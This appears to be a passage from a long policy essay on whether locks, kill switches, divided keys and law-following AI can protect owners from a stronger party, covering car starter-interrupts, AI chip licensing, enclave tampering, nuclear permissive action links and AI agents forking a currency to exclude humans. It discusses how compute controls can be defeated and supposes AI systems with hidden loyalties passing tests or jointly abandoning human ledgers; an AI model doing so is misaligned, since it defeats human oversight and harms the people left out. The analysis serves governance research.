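Szabo first proposed his car loan with an electronic lock in 1994. He noted that the lock would need safety exceptions, for example to avoid disabling a car travelling at 75 miles an hour. By the mid-2000s lenders were fitting starter-interrupt devices, which can stop a car from starting after a missed payment. *Smart contracts expand credit* (2006), a post on Szabo's blog Unenumerated, quotes a description of two versions. In one, the borrower gets a new code from the dealer after each payment, and in the other the dealer controls the device remotely.

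The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sued the loan company USASF Servicing in 2023 over its use of these devices. According to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*, the company wrongly activated them nearly 80,000 times to sound warning beeps or disable cars. Its procedure was to sound the beeps for four days after a missed payment and disable the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sues auto loan servicer for UDAAP violations* (2023) reports that USASF admitted disabling cars at least 5,200 times when the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay, because of programming, system and human errors. USASF went bankrupt and didn't defend the case. In November 2024 a court ordered it to pay a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief to customers.

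These drivers had possession of their cars and, presumably in most cases, a legal right to drive them, but they lost the use of the cars because somebody else held the key. A reader of Szabo's blog had predicted such trouble in 2006, writing that he wouldn't give a lender the codes to his car until he had the password to the lender's bank account. Szabo agreed that the devices gave lenders too much power, unlike the back door in his own design, which only a missed payment could open. A car could check a ledger for payments, but it would need an oracle to confirm payments made through a bank. A promise the borrower made over the phone would be even harder to check.

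He also suggested giving the key to a neutral third party, acting as an arbitrator or on a court's behalf. This would help when several lenders have claims on the same car, because a later lender may otherwise not know that an earlier one can switch the car off. It would also have helped USASF's customers. But if the stronger party controls the courts, Alice needs a neutral party that no court can command.

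*Smart Liens* describes a different design, in which a machine works only if both parties identify themselves to it. Each robot in the factory could require signatures from both the operator and the shareholders. The shareholders could then stop the robots by refusing to sign, but they still couldn't make the operator sign, deliver any goods or pay a dividend.

### Stolen harvesters in Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, base their account on an unnamed contact in the city. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where people in Ukraine tracked them to a village using the machines' satellite positioning equipment. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that somebody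 had locked them remotely.

The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, at least for a while. But the machines ended up at a farm near Grozny and were not returned to Melitopol. The contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could make some money from spare parts even if the consultants failed. DW reports that some experts also thought the software could be hacked. There was already a market for such work, since some American farmers had used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's limits on repairs.

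The Washington Times (2022) says that the dealership switched the machines off. DW mentions a comment from Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen equipment, confirming that the machines had been locked, without naming who did it. Who locked them didn't matter much in this case, because the dealer and the manufacturers were on the same side. A farmer who had bought one of the harvesters would have had less protection against the manufacturer itself. DW notes that John Deere's licence doesn't let owners or independent mechanics change the software, and that critics worry about machines being disabled for other reasons. If Alice owned a harvester and the stronger party could give orders to its manufacturer, the harvester might stop working even if her shed was secure.

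A thief can also block a remote command by removing the machine's antenna or parking it in a metal building. The codes that some car lenders used don't have this weakness, because the car stops unless a new code arrives. But anyone who can block the codes can then disable the owner's machine. If Alice's harvester needs a new code every month, the stronger party can stop her from using it by cutting her communications during the harvest.

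An owner who can remotely disable a stolen machine may still be unable to recover it, even if it drives itself. DW says that John Deere already advertises machines that need a farmer only to refuel them every few hours. In principle, Alice could sign a command that brings her harvester home from Chechnya. The trip would take at least 28 hours at 25 miles an hour, with several stops for fuel, and the thieves could stop the harvester by parking a truck in front of it. A robot that could push past the truck, or guard the factory gate, might get her property back. Her key would determine whom that robot obeyed, but its success would depend on whether it was stronger than the robots on the other side.

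### Licences and location checks for AI chips

The robots in an automated factory may depend on computing power in a data centre, where the chips are much harder to replace or rewire than a tractor's controller. These chips are also well suited to cryptographic locks because they already process information.

To license a chip, the manufacturer could build a public key and a counter into it. Whoever holds the matching private key signs a licence that allows that chip to run for, say, 1,000 hours. The chip checks the signature, counts down and stops at zero unless another licence arrives. The licence can come on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on this "offline licensing" without waiting for more ambitious designs. The factory's shareholders could hold the private key through a threshold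 scheme and issue a new licence each month. They could then stop the chips by withholding the licence, which may or may not deter a seizure.

Checking a chip's location can rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its own private key and returns it, and the server measures the total delay *t*. No signal travels faster than light, at speed *c*, so the chip's distance *d* must satisfy

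*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back. Real networks are slower and less direct, so the estimate is rough. A dishonest operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without moving it, unless someone has copied its key.

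Governments want location checks mainly to catch smugglers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, concludes that this kind of check, combined with physical inspections, is the strongest practical approach. It would cost smugglers money and give investigators leads, but the report also finds significant shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers.

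In 2025 Nvidia, the leading manufacturer of AI chips, introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove where their chips are and supplies records for US government audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips.

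The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require checks on exported chips more widely. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and would accept periodic inspections as one way to comply. Rehman objects that operators could hide smuggled chips before announced inspections.

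Finding a chip is different from switching it off. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them. This objection is strong against a single key that disables every chip. It is weaker if each owner has a separate key, though someone would still have to design and update the lock.

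### Flexible guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would put something like a proplet around an AI chip. Each chip and its memory would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, which all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through. The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the chip has done without revealing the details, for instance that a company used less than a certain amount of computing to train a model. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking work without a valid licence or stopping the chip when it can't prove that it is near an approved location.

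If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the statements. It can also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But they suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Whoever signs those updates could therefore shut down every chip within three months by no longer signing them.

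The proposal leaves open who should set the rules. The chip's owner could set them alone, or a group of governments could have to agree on them. Petrie and colleagues are writing about arms-control agreements between countries, and they acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could be seriously abused. Their main safeguard is to require approval from several major states. This would make it hard for one government to stop Alice's chips, but it would also give a group of governments a new power over her property. An owner worried about her own government might prefer chips whose rules only she can change, though other people might reasonably worry about what she would do with those chips.

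As of late 2026, the full system is still a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described these devices as "conceptual" in June 2025, and Petrie and colleagues thought that reaching a very high standard of security could take several years. They expect early versions to use existing security features, with locks, seals and cameras protecting the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also covers ways to modify existing hardware. Seals and cameras can help inspectors discover that somebody has opened a machine, but they won't protect it from an army that has occupied the building and doesn't care about being detected.

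### When somebody opens the machine

All these locks depend on tamper resistance, a device's ability to protect its secrets and rules from someone who physically possesses it. Many processors already have a secure enclave, a protected area where a program can run without the computer's operator being able to read its data. In 2025 several teams of researchers showed that people with physical access could defeat enclaves from the leading manufacturers. They put inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory, observed or altered the data passing between them, and in some cases recovered the keys that an enclave uses to prove it is genuine. The manufacturers generally said they had not designed the enclaves to resist such attacks.

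Recovering a key may be worse than unlocking one chip, because an attacker can then make ordinary software produce the same signatures as a protected chip. A laptop near the location server could answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away. If the key belonged to Alice's licensed chip, she might believe the chip had stopped at the end of the month when it was still working for somebody else.

Petrie and colleagues' enclosure would make these attacks harder because it would contain the connection between the chip and its memory. The attacker would first have to open the enclosure without setting off the erasure. Nobody has shown that a mass-produced AI chip can resist a government with laboratories and plenty of time, and Petrie and colleagues note that no suitable standard exists for protecting such chips from tampering. A party that has seized a large data centre can also lose some chips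 while learning to open them. If it destroys 1,000 of its 100,000 chips this way, it has lost 1% of its supply and may have found a method that works on the rest.

Even a perfect lock would protect only the machines that have one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any country able to manufacture chips could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without locks. If every chip in use today were locked, and a factory added half that number of unlocked chips each year, half of all chips would be unlocked after two years. A stronger party that controls the factories and can wait can therefore replace Alice's machines instead of breaking into them.

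Computing does have one advantage over a field or a harvester, because its output is information. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could let another country run a powerful model on that country's own sealed chips. The country couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer couldn't read the country's questions or ever cut off its access. Alice could use the same design to keep an AI system working for her after its maker turned against her, as long as she had the chips and could power them. If the stronger party took the chips, encryption could still prevent it from reading her work, but that party could stop her from using the system by unplugging them.

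## Does the power to switch machines off protect their owners?

A company or army that seizes Alice's machines usually wants to use them. If she can switch the machines off, it has a reason to pay her rent even when no court would force it to. Workers have a similar power, because a factory owner who wants the looms running needs people to run them. Trammell and Ho suggest that when robots do all the work, an off switch could give this power to the robots' owners.

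### Capital with a kill switch

In their proposal, each citizen would own some valuable equipment or buildings. Each item would have a built-in control that let the owner steer, stop or wreck it at short notice. Citizens could then withhold capital, as workers withhold labour in a strike.

Trammell and Ho use the idea to show what very direct control over capital would look like, and they don't recommend it outright. They admit it might sound cartoonish, and that putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done badly. They think it is worth considering for people who are especially worried about politics in a world where labour is worth little.

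Their main reason is that other ways of sharing wealth depend on powerful people continuing to cooperate. Today, a rich citizen who cheats on taxes faces a legal system that other rich citizens pay for, and they keep paying partly because they would be punished if they stopped. That could continue indefinitely, but a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it. Robot owners might also happen to settle into a habit of dealing only with people who give something to the poor each year, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that. A switch would give the people who receive the money some bargaining power of their own.

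Citizens could buy such machines out of a basic income, but there may be reasons for the state to provide them instead. Trammell and Ho suggest that people used to living on wages might save too little. Spreading control might also protect everyone, much as the American Founders argued that widespread gun ownership would protect gun owners' neighbours from an oppressive state. And the state could perhaps install the switches more cheaply, or at least sooner, than millions of small shareholders could by asking companies for them. The comparison with guns slightly overstates the protection a switch gives, because a gun owner can threaten whoever comes to the door, while Alice's switch affects only her own machine.

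### How much rent a switch can protect

Trammell and Ho don't model the bargaining, but an invented example shows what it depends on. Suppose a company uses Alice's robot for a year, earns *V* from it and pays her rent *r*. The company could instead seize the robot, at cost *C*. Alice would then try to disable it and would succeed with probability *p*. If she succeeded, the company would be left with *S*, which is what it could still earn from the parts or a replacement, minus the cost of replacing the robot.

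If the company pays, it keeps *V* − *r*. If it seizes the robot, it gets on average

(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *S* − *C*.

So paying is at least as good as seizing as long as

*r* ≤ *p* × (*V* − *S*) + *C*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *S* is 20 and *p* is 0.5, and the police answer to the company, so seizure costs it nothing. Alice's rent is then safe up to 0.5 × 80 = 40. If other robots can build a replacement so cheaply that *S* is 95, the limit falls to 2.5. Even a switch that never failed would then protect a rent of only 5. A court that made seizure cost the company 60 would raise the limit from 2.5 to 62.5.

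Strikes likewise work badly when the employer can easily hire other people. When robots build robots, most machines are easy to replace, so ordinary robots are probably a poor place for a switch. A switch would protect more rent in something that takes years to build, such as a power station or a chip factory, but a destruction mechanism would also be most dangerous there.

### Would Alice use it?

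The probability *p* depends on whether Alice would use the switch as well as on whether it works. Once the company has taken her robot, she gains nothing by destroying it. The company can offer her 1 a year to leave it alone, and if she has no other income she may well accept. Suppose the switch works 90% of the time, but the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would use it. Then *p* is 0.09, and if *S* is 20, her rent is safe only up to 7.2.

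For an owner who rents her robot to a company, a switch that can stop and restart the robot is more useful than one that destroys it. The company loses money every day the robot is idle, which gives it a reason to pay her that it wouldn't have if the robot were destroyed. Her threat is even more believable if the robot runs on a licence that expires unless she renews it, because she can then carry out the threat by doing nothing. But the company can use force to get her signature, and she loses her rent while the robot is off. Owners would need a fund to cover that lost income, like the strike funds that unions keep.

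*S* also depends on how many owners act together. Suppose ten million citizens each own one robot. If Alice alone stops hers, the other robots can soon build another, and *S* is 95. If most owners stop theirs at once, including the robots that make robots, *S* might be 20. Together, the owners could protect a rent of 40 each, compared with only 2.5 for Alice on her own.

A company that understood this would seize a few robots at a time, perhaps starting with those of unpopular people. Every other owner would then have to give up some rent to defend a stranger, knowing that one more idle robot makes almost no difference. Unions overcome this problem with votes, picket lines and social pressure. Owners could write a smart contract under which all their licences lapse if 60% of them vote that a seizure was unjust. No owner would then have to act alone, but the company could buy votes, and many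 owners would vote to keep their own income.

### Blackmail and accidents

The same switch could help Alice take money that nobody owes her. If the company owes her 10 and has no other robot to use, it would still rather pay up to 40 than seize hers. The problem is worse when strangers depend on the machine. A pump might earn its user 100 a year while supplying water to a town that would lose 10,000 if it stopped. If one in a million owners tried to blackmail people this way each year, ten million owners would produce ten cases a year, and thieves with stolen keys would add more. Catching the blackmailers would again require police.

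Stopping the pump could instead require the agreement of most of a thousand owners and a week's notice to the town. This would make blackmail harder, but it would also give the company more owners to bribe and a week to find another pump.

Accidents that happen one at a time cause little loss. Even if each switch wrongly destroyed its robot once in a thousand years, the average loss in the example would be 0.08 a year. The danger is that ten million switches running the same software could fail on the same day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians could restore those computers, but not ten million robots that had destroyed themselves.

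### Who installs the switch?

If the state installs the switches, it could keep a master key or use a lock its engineers know how to open. Citizens would need a way to check its work. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes how designers approached a similar problem with sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Each side suspected that equipment built by the other would have hidden functions. One proposal was for the builder to supply several devices and let the other side choose some to take apart. After both sides had sealed the sensor, it would generate its signing key internally, so that neither side ever knew the key.

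If the state sabotaged 10% of the switches and citizens dismantled 50 at random, the chance of finding no sabotaged switch would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, provided their experts could recognise sabotage. But a flaw in the design would be in every switch and might look like an ordinary mistake. A later government could also send out a harmful update or let factories build new robots without switches. Citizens would have to insist on inspections while they still had votes or labour that the government needed. Trammell and Ho similarly urge people to act before their politically feasible options begin to shrink.

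### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin has proposed a switch for a different purpose, to slow down dangerous AI. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) prefers to start with legal liability for harm AI systems cause. If that proved too weak, he would choose a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware (quoted in Bitcoinist).

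Vitalik Buterin has proposed that large-scale AI chips contain a trusted component that lets them run only if they receive three signatures every week, from three major international institutions. At least one of the institutions must have no military ties. By withholding their signatures in an emergency, the institutions could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, while people worked out what to do. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports that he made the same case when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause in building large AI data centres. Buterin thought preparing this capability for a critical moment would be more effective than merely slowing down now.

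The same three signatures would unlock every chip. Nobody could keep one chip running without letting all the others run, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its army. Buterin cares about this because he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and safety laws usually exempt them. He would exclude consumer hardware, and he expects the weekly inconvenience to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

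This avoids some of the weaknesses of Alice's switch. The institutions can carry out their threat by doing nothing, they don't live on rent from the chips, and they don't need millions of people to act together. They also can't shut down her chips alone. But for the same reason, if somebody stole her chips, the institutions could stop the thief only by stopping every hospital and business that relied on such chips. They might do that to resist a coup, but they wouldn't do it for one owner.

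Because all three must sign, any one of them could stop everything, perhaps by accident. If each institution independently failed to sign one week in a hundred, the chance of getting through a year without a stoppage would be 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%. A grace period would make accidental stoppages less likely, but it would also delay a deliberate pause. Buterin presents the scheme as a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

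### How nuclear weapons are locked

If several institutions can hold the keys to computing power, they could perhaps hold the keys to robot soldiers as well. Some governments already use codes to control nuclear weapons.

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reported that American nuclear weapons in allied countries had only token guards. Visitors to a German airfield had found a bomber ready to take off with live weapons and a foreign pilot. According to Anderson, they asked the lone 18-year-old American sentry what he would do if the pilot took off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and one of them told him to shoot the bomb instead. Kennedy ordered technical controls for the roughly 7,000 weapons the United States had placed with NATO commands.

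The result was the permissive action link, a coded lock built so deeply into a weapon that a thief can't easily reach it. American weapons follow a rule with three conditions:

1. **Authorisation.** The president, or a lawful successor, has approved the weapon's use, and somebody has entered the code.
2. **Environment.** The weapon has sensed the conditions it would meet in real use. A missile warhead has to experience weightlessness, and an artillery shell has to experience thousands of times the force of gravity.
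3. **Intent.** The officer in command has given an unmistakable order. For a land-based intercontinental missile, two officers must each turn a key.

If a thief tampers with the weapon, it can wreck its own parts without causing a nuclear explosion. The designers assumed that a hostile government would sacrifice several bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. They aimed to make a stolen weapon useless even to people who had its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. In terms of Alice's bargain, they wanted *p* close to 1 and *S* close to zero.

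They had advantages she wouldn't have. The United States spent enormous sums on a few thousand weapons, surrounded them with soldiers and had rival agencies try to break the locks. Even so, about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks some twenty years after the work began. The nuclear expert Bruce Blair says that Strategic Air Command disliked the new policy, kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 until 1977 and lied to presidents about it. Others say only one of the codes was set to zeros. If Blair is right, the people who operated the weapons made the lock useless without breaking it.

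In the late 1970s, American planners began to worry that a Soviet strike could kill everyone who was able to authorise a response. One solution was to divide the authority in advance. Anderson gives the example of a British rule under which two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon if the prime minister were dead. This extends the method that used a line to split Alice's key. The code is a point on an axis. Each minister gets a point on a random line through the code, and each general gets a point on a random plane containing that line. Two ministers can find the line from their points, while three generals, or one minister and two generals, can find the plane. The code is where the line or plane meets the axis.

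Britain's missile submarines use a simpler arrangement. Safes on board hold the arming material and a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. The officers can fire if they agree to, so their judgment is the final safeguard.

Such judgment mattered on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to force it to the surface. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

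More checks don't always add much safety. In 2007 the US Air Force accidentally flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for 36 hours. Five checks should have caught the mistake. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times. But people had stopped checking carefully because they relied on one another, and the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal one.

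These locks also leave the president unchecked. Anderson writes that dual control applies at every level below the president. The system stops a pilot or a general from using a weapon without the president's approval, which strengthens the president's control. If Alice fears the president, putting the same system on robot soldiers would make her position worse.

### Several keys for an automated army

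Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with judges able to veto them. The limit on how much military AI one person can direct has to be low, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

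Cryptography could build the approvals into the robots. For example, each robot soldier could need a new licence every month, signed by any three of the president, the leaders of the two houses of parliament, the chief justice and a council of regional governors. A president who dismissed parliament might lose the army when the licences ran out. But a month is too long, since the South Korean declaration of martial law lasted about six hours. Daily licences would stop the army sooner, but a foreign enemy could disable it by cutting off its communications for a day.

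The environment condition used in nuclear weapons suggests a way to reduce this problem. Robots could defend the border under a long licence but require extra signatures before using force in the capital. They would need a reliable way to determine their location, and the extra signatures could cause delays when an honest government needed them in the capital quickly.

Small operations are harder to cover. Automated police might carry out thousands of evictions a day, too many for five senior officials to review. The officials would probably sign a general authorisation and leave the details to whoever runs the police. To protect Alice's flat, the robots could require every eviction to have a warrant signed with a judge's private key. This would stop forged warrants but not warrants signed by a corrupt judge.

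Divided keys would also leave far fewer people able to refuse. A president who wants to use human soldiers against parliament needs thousands of them to cooperate, but in this scheme the president needs only two other signatures. The other key holders might owe their jobs to the president, and they would be far from where the robots were operating, relying on reports that an AI system might have written. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was probably a false alarm, because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. A well-made false report might give a key holder no such clue.

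Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove some safeguards but gives reasons to think they would still help. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and officials who would lose their share of authority have a reason to resist. Some leaders might also consider seizing power only if it were easy. That last point is plausible, since even a cheap lock stops many people who would steal from an open house but would never plan a burglary.

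The safeguards also have to cover the software. If most military robots share the same code, a hacker who finds one flaw might control them without any of the keys.

### Enforcers that obey the law

A different approach is to build robots that refuse illegal orders, whoever signs them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, notes that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, which assumes that an agent has an independent duty to obey the law.

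Human officials obey the law partly because they could go to prison or be sued, but these threats don't deter an AI henchman. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same thing in an American state with strong legal immunity, there might be nobody to sue, since the AI isn't a legal person and the staff didn't know the note was false. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the AI itself has to refuse to break the law.

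Older proposals tried to translate a few laws into code, but current models can read the laws themselves. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams. They prefer to constrain AI with law rather than moral principles because elected legislatures make laws, people can look them up, and courts can settle disagreements about them.

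Suppose the president sends a law-following robot to evict Alice without a court order. It should refuse, as should every other robot of its kind. That would protect her better than the keys, because nobody has to review her case. But if parliament passes a law confiscating her flat and the courts uphold it, the robot will evict her, whereas a human officer might still hesitate.

Much therefore depends on who decides what the law means. A robot that relied on its own reading might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding the executive never reach a court. The robot would also have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge when making its prediction. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether a robot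 could lawfully reject one. A single judge who could change the behaviour of every robot in the country would be an obvious target for pressure, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

A government could also ruin Alice without breaking the law. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, and that cheap AI labour could let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. For example, a government could lawfully inspect her flat so often that she might decide to sell it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the related point that laws written for humans may be inadequate for actions that become harmful only at an AI system's speed and scale.

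The two approaches protect her in different cases:

| What the stronger party does | Robots that need several keys | Robots that obey the law |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a coup | Stopped if enough key holders refuse | Stopped if the robots' training holds |
| Evicts Alice without a court order | Succeeds if a general authorisation covers it | Stopped if the robots' training holds |
| Passes a law to confiscate her flat | Stopped only if key holders defy the law | Succeeds unless a court strikes the law down |
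| Installs loyal judges and key holders | Succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Builds other robots without safeguards | Succeeds if those robots are strong enough | Succeeds if those robots are strong enough |

With divided keys, Alice has to trust the key holders, the people who choose them and the makers of the locks. If she relies on law-following robots instead, she has to trust the developers who train them, the testers, the judges and the legislature. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that before governments give agents any power, they verify that the agents obey the law even when told not to. This is sensible, but a robot with a hidden loyalty might pass the test.

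A country could use both. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only AI agents certified as law-following, and government AI agents that refuse to deal with uncertified ones. Whoever holds the certifier's key could then approve a disloyal agent for every robot at once, so several independent institutions should have to sign each certificate. They would also need to sign every software update, since an update could change the instructions of a robot that had already passed its test.

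## Why would others honour a claim its owner cannot enforce?

Robots that need several keys to act, or that obey the law, might stop the stronger party from taking what Alice owns, but they wouldn't make anyone sell her bread. Her bitcoin is useful because a baker will accept it, and the baker accepts it because the miller will. If they all stopped accepting it, Alice would go hungry even though nobody had stolen anything and she still had her coin, her key and an accurate entry on the ledger.

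*Bitcoin 1, Bitcoin 2, ...* (Garratt and Wallace, 2016) treats bitcoin as a pure case of this dependence. Bitcoin gives no pleasure, isn't useful for making anything, and pays no dividend, so people give up goods for it only because they expect others to do the same later. In the paper's model, young people can sell some of their goods for bitcoin and spend the coins when they are old. A constant positive price can be an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone expects the price to last, nobody gains by acting differently. A price of zero is always an equilibrium too, because someone who expects to get nothing for a coin tomorrow won't give up anything for it today.

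In the model, a price cannot stay positive until a date everyone knows and then drop to zero. If every baker will refuse bitcoin from 1 January, nobody wants to hold it on 31 December, so bakers refuse it that day too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the present. A collapse therefore has to come as a surprise. If the chance of one is 1% in each period, the chance of at least one within 68 periods is 1 − 0.99⁶⁸, or just under half.

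### Leaving Alice behind

Suppose AI systems run the farms, mills and bakeries and hold 90% of the coins on Alice's ledger, while humans hold the other 10%. The AI systems could adopt a new currency and stop accepting the old one.

They wouldn't have to dislike humans to do this. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, suggests that AI agents might use their own currencies as a safety measure, so that a crash in high-speed trading between machines would be less likely to spread to the human economy. It adds that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents will have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, and that exchanges between the two kinds of currency may need human oversight. This is reassuring as long as the agents want something from humans. If they don't, nobody has much reason to keep open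 the exchange where Alice could swap her coins for theirs.

A fork would be easier to start than a new currency. *Blockchain Economics* (Abadi and Brunnermeier, 2018) points out that a fork gives existing holders as many new coins as they had old ones, so they have more reason to adopt it than a currency they must buy from an outside issuer. The producers could copy every balance except the human ones. If humans held 10% of the old coins, an AI with 0.9% of the old coins would have 1% of the new ones. Ethereum's users did something similar to one thief in 2016. The producers would probably copy the balances from a date before they announced the fork, because otherwise Alice could sell her coins to an AI in time for it to collect the new ones.

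Nobody needs Alice's key for any of this. Her own node would keep following the old rules and showing her coin, and she could still spend it with humans who had something to sell. A farmer who still had his farm might take it, but he would need seed and spare parts. If their makers accepted only the new coin, he would soon want that instead.

### What might keep producers on the old ledger

Users are one source of resistance to a new ledger. *What Satoshi Did* argues that anyone can copy Bitcoin's code, but that the community of people around it is hard to duplicate. That helps Alice only if many users are human. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes efforts to give AI agents direct access to money, on blockchains and through the traditional financial system. If agents came to make up most of a ledger's users, they could agree on new software and install it within an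 hour.

A smart contract could make it expensive to leave the old ledger. For example, a bakery might lock up coins worth a year's sales and forfeit them if it refuses a customer's payment. Even if an honest oracle reported the refusal, this penalty would deter one bakery from leaving alone but wouldn't stop all of them from leaving together, because the deposit consists of old coins, which lose their value if everyone leaves. A deposit in the new currency would keep its value, but the new ledger's users would have to enforce a rule that favoured people they had just left out.

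Garratt and Wallace note that a coin can't become worthless if it pays a dividend in something useful. Suppose each coin pays one loaf of bread a year. At a price of ten loaves it returns 10% a year, and at a price of one loaf it returns 100%, so somebody would buy it well before the price reached zero. Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches (2016) similarly find that adding productive capital to their model prevents the value of private currencies from sliding towards zero. But somebody has to supply the bread, and Garratt and Wallace think such a coin would need a legal structure that makes someone responsible for paying, which Bitcoin lacks. A government could also support a coin by collecting taxes in it, but then the stronger party would choose the coin.

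### The fear of being next

Self-interest might also lead the producers to stay. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, makes this argument in *The case for AI property rights*. If AIs took everything humans own, he argues, each AI would have to wonder whether it was next. Even an AI that kept its property would suffer, because others would work and invest less, leaving less to buy. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, when they could change the law and would easily win a war. His main explanation is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards.

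Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect everyone else to. The arrangement doesn't depend on affection or on who would win a fight. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, had already proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, but its argument relies on humans and AIs making many small trades that benefit both. Assadi's argument still applies if humans do no useful work and live entirely off what they own.

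The argument requires AIs to have property of their own, so Assadi wants the law to let them earn wages and own things. A shared ledger suits the argument well because the same rule protects every holder. If a fork dropped Alice's balance, every AI would see that the fork's users make exceptions to that rule.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related case for bringing AIs into existing law. Firms run by AI could build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow faster by leasing factories and power from humans, so firms that accept human rules should outcompete those that leave. Patel compares them to Americans with six-figure incomes, who give roughly 20% of their pay to old people. Few of these Americans would give strangers that much voluntarily, but they pay because it is easier than emigrating or becoming outlaws. They might leave if they had to give up 99%.

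The comparison leaves out that old people vote and that most workers expect to be old one day. A reader commenting on Patel's post objected that groups rarely keep political power after losing all their economic power. The leasing argument is stronger, but it will weaken with time because it depends on humans controlling factories that AIs can't yet build for themselves.

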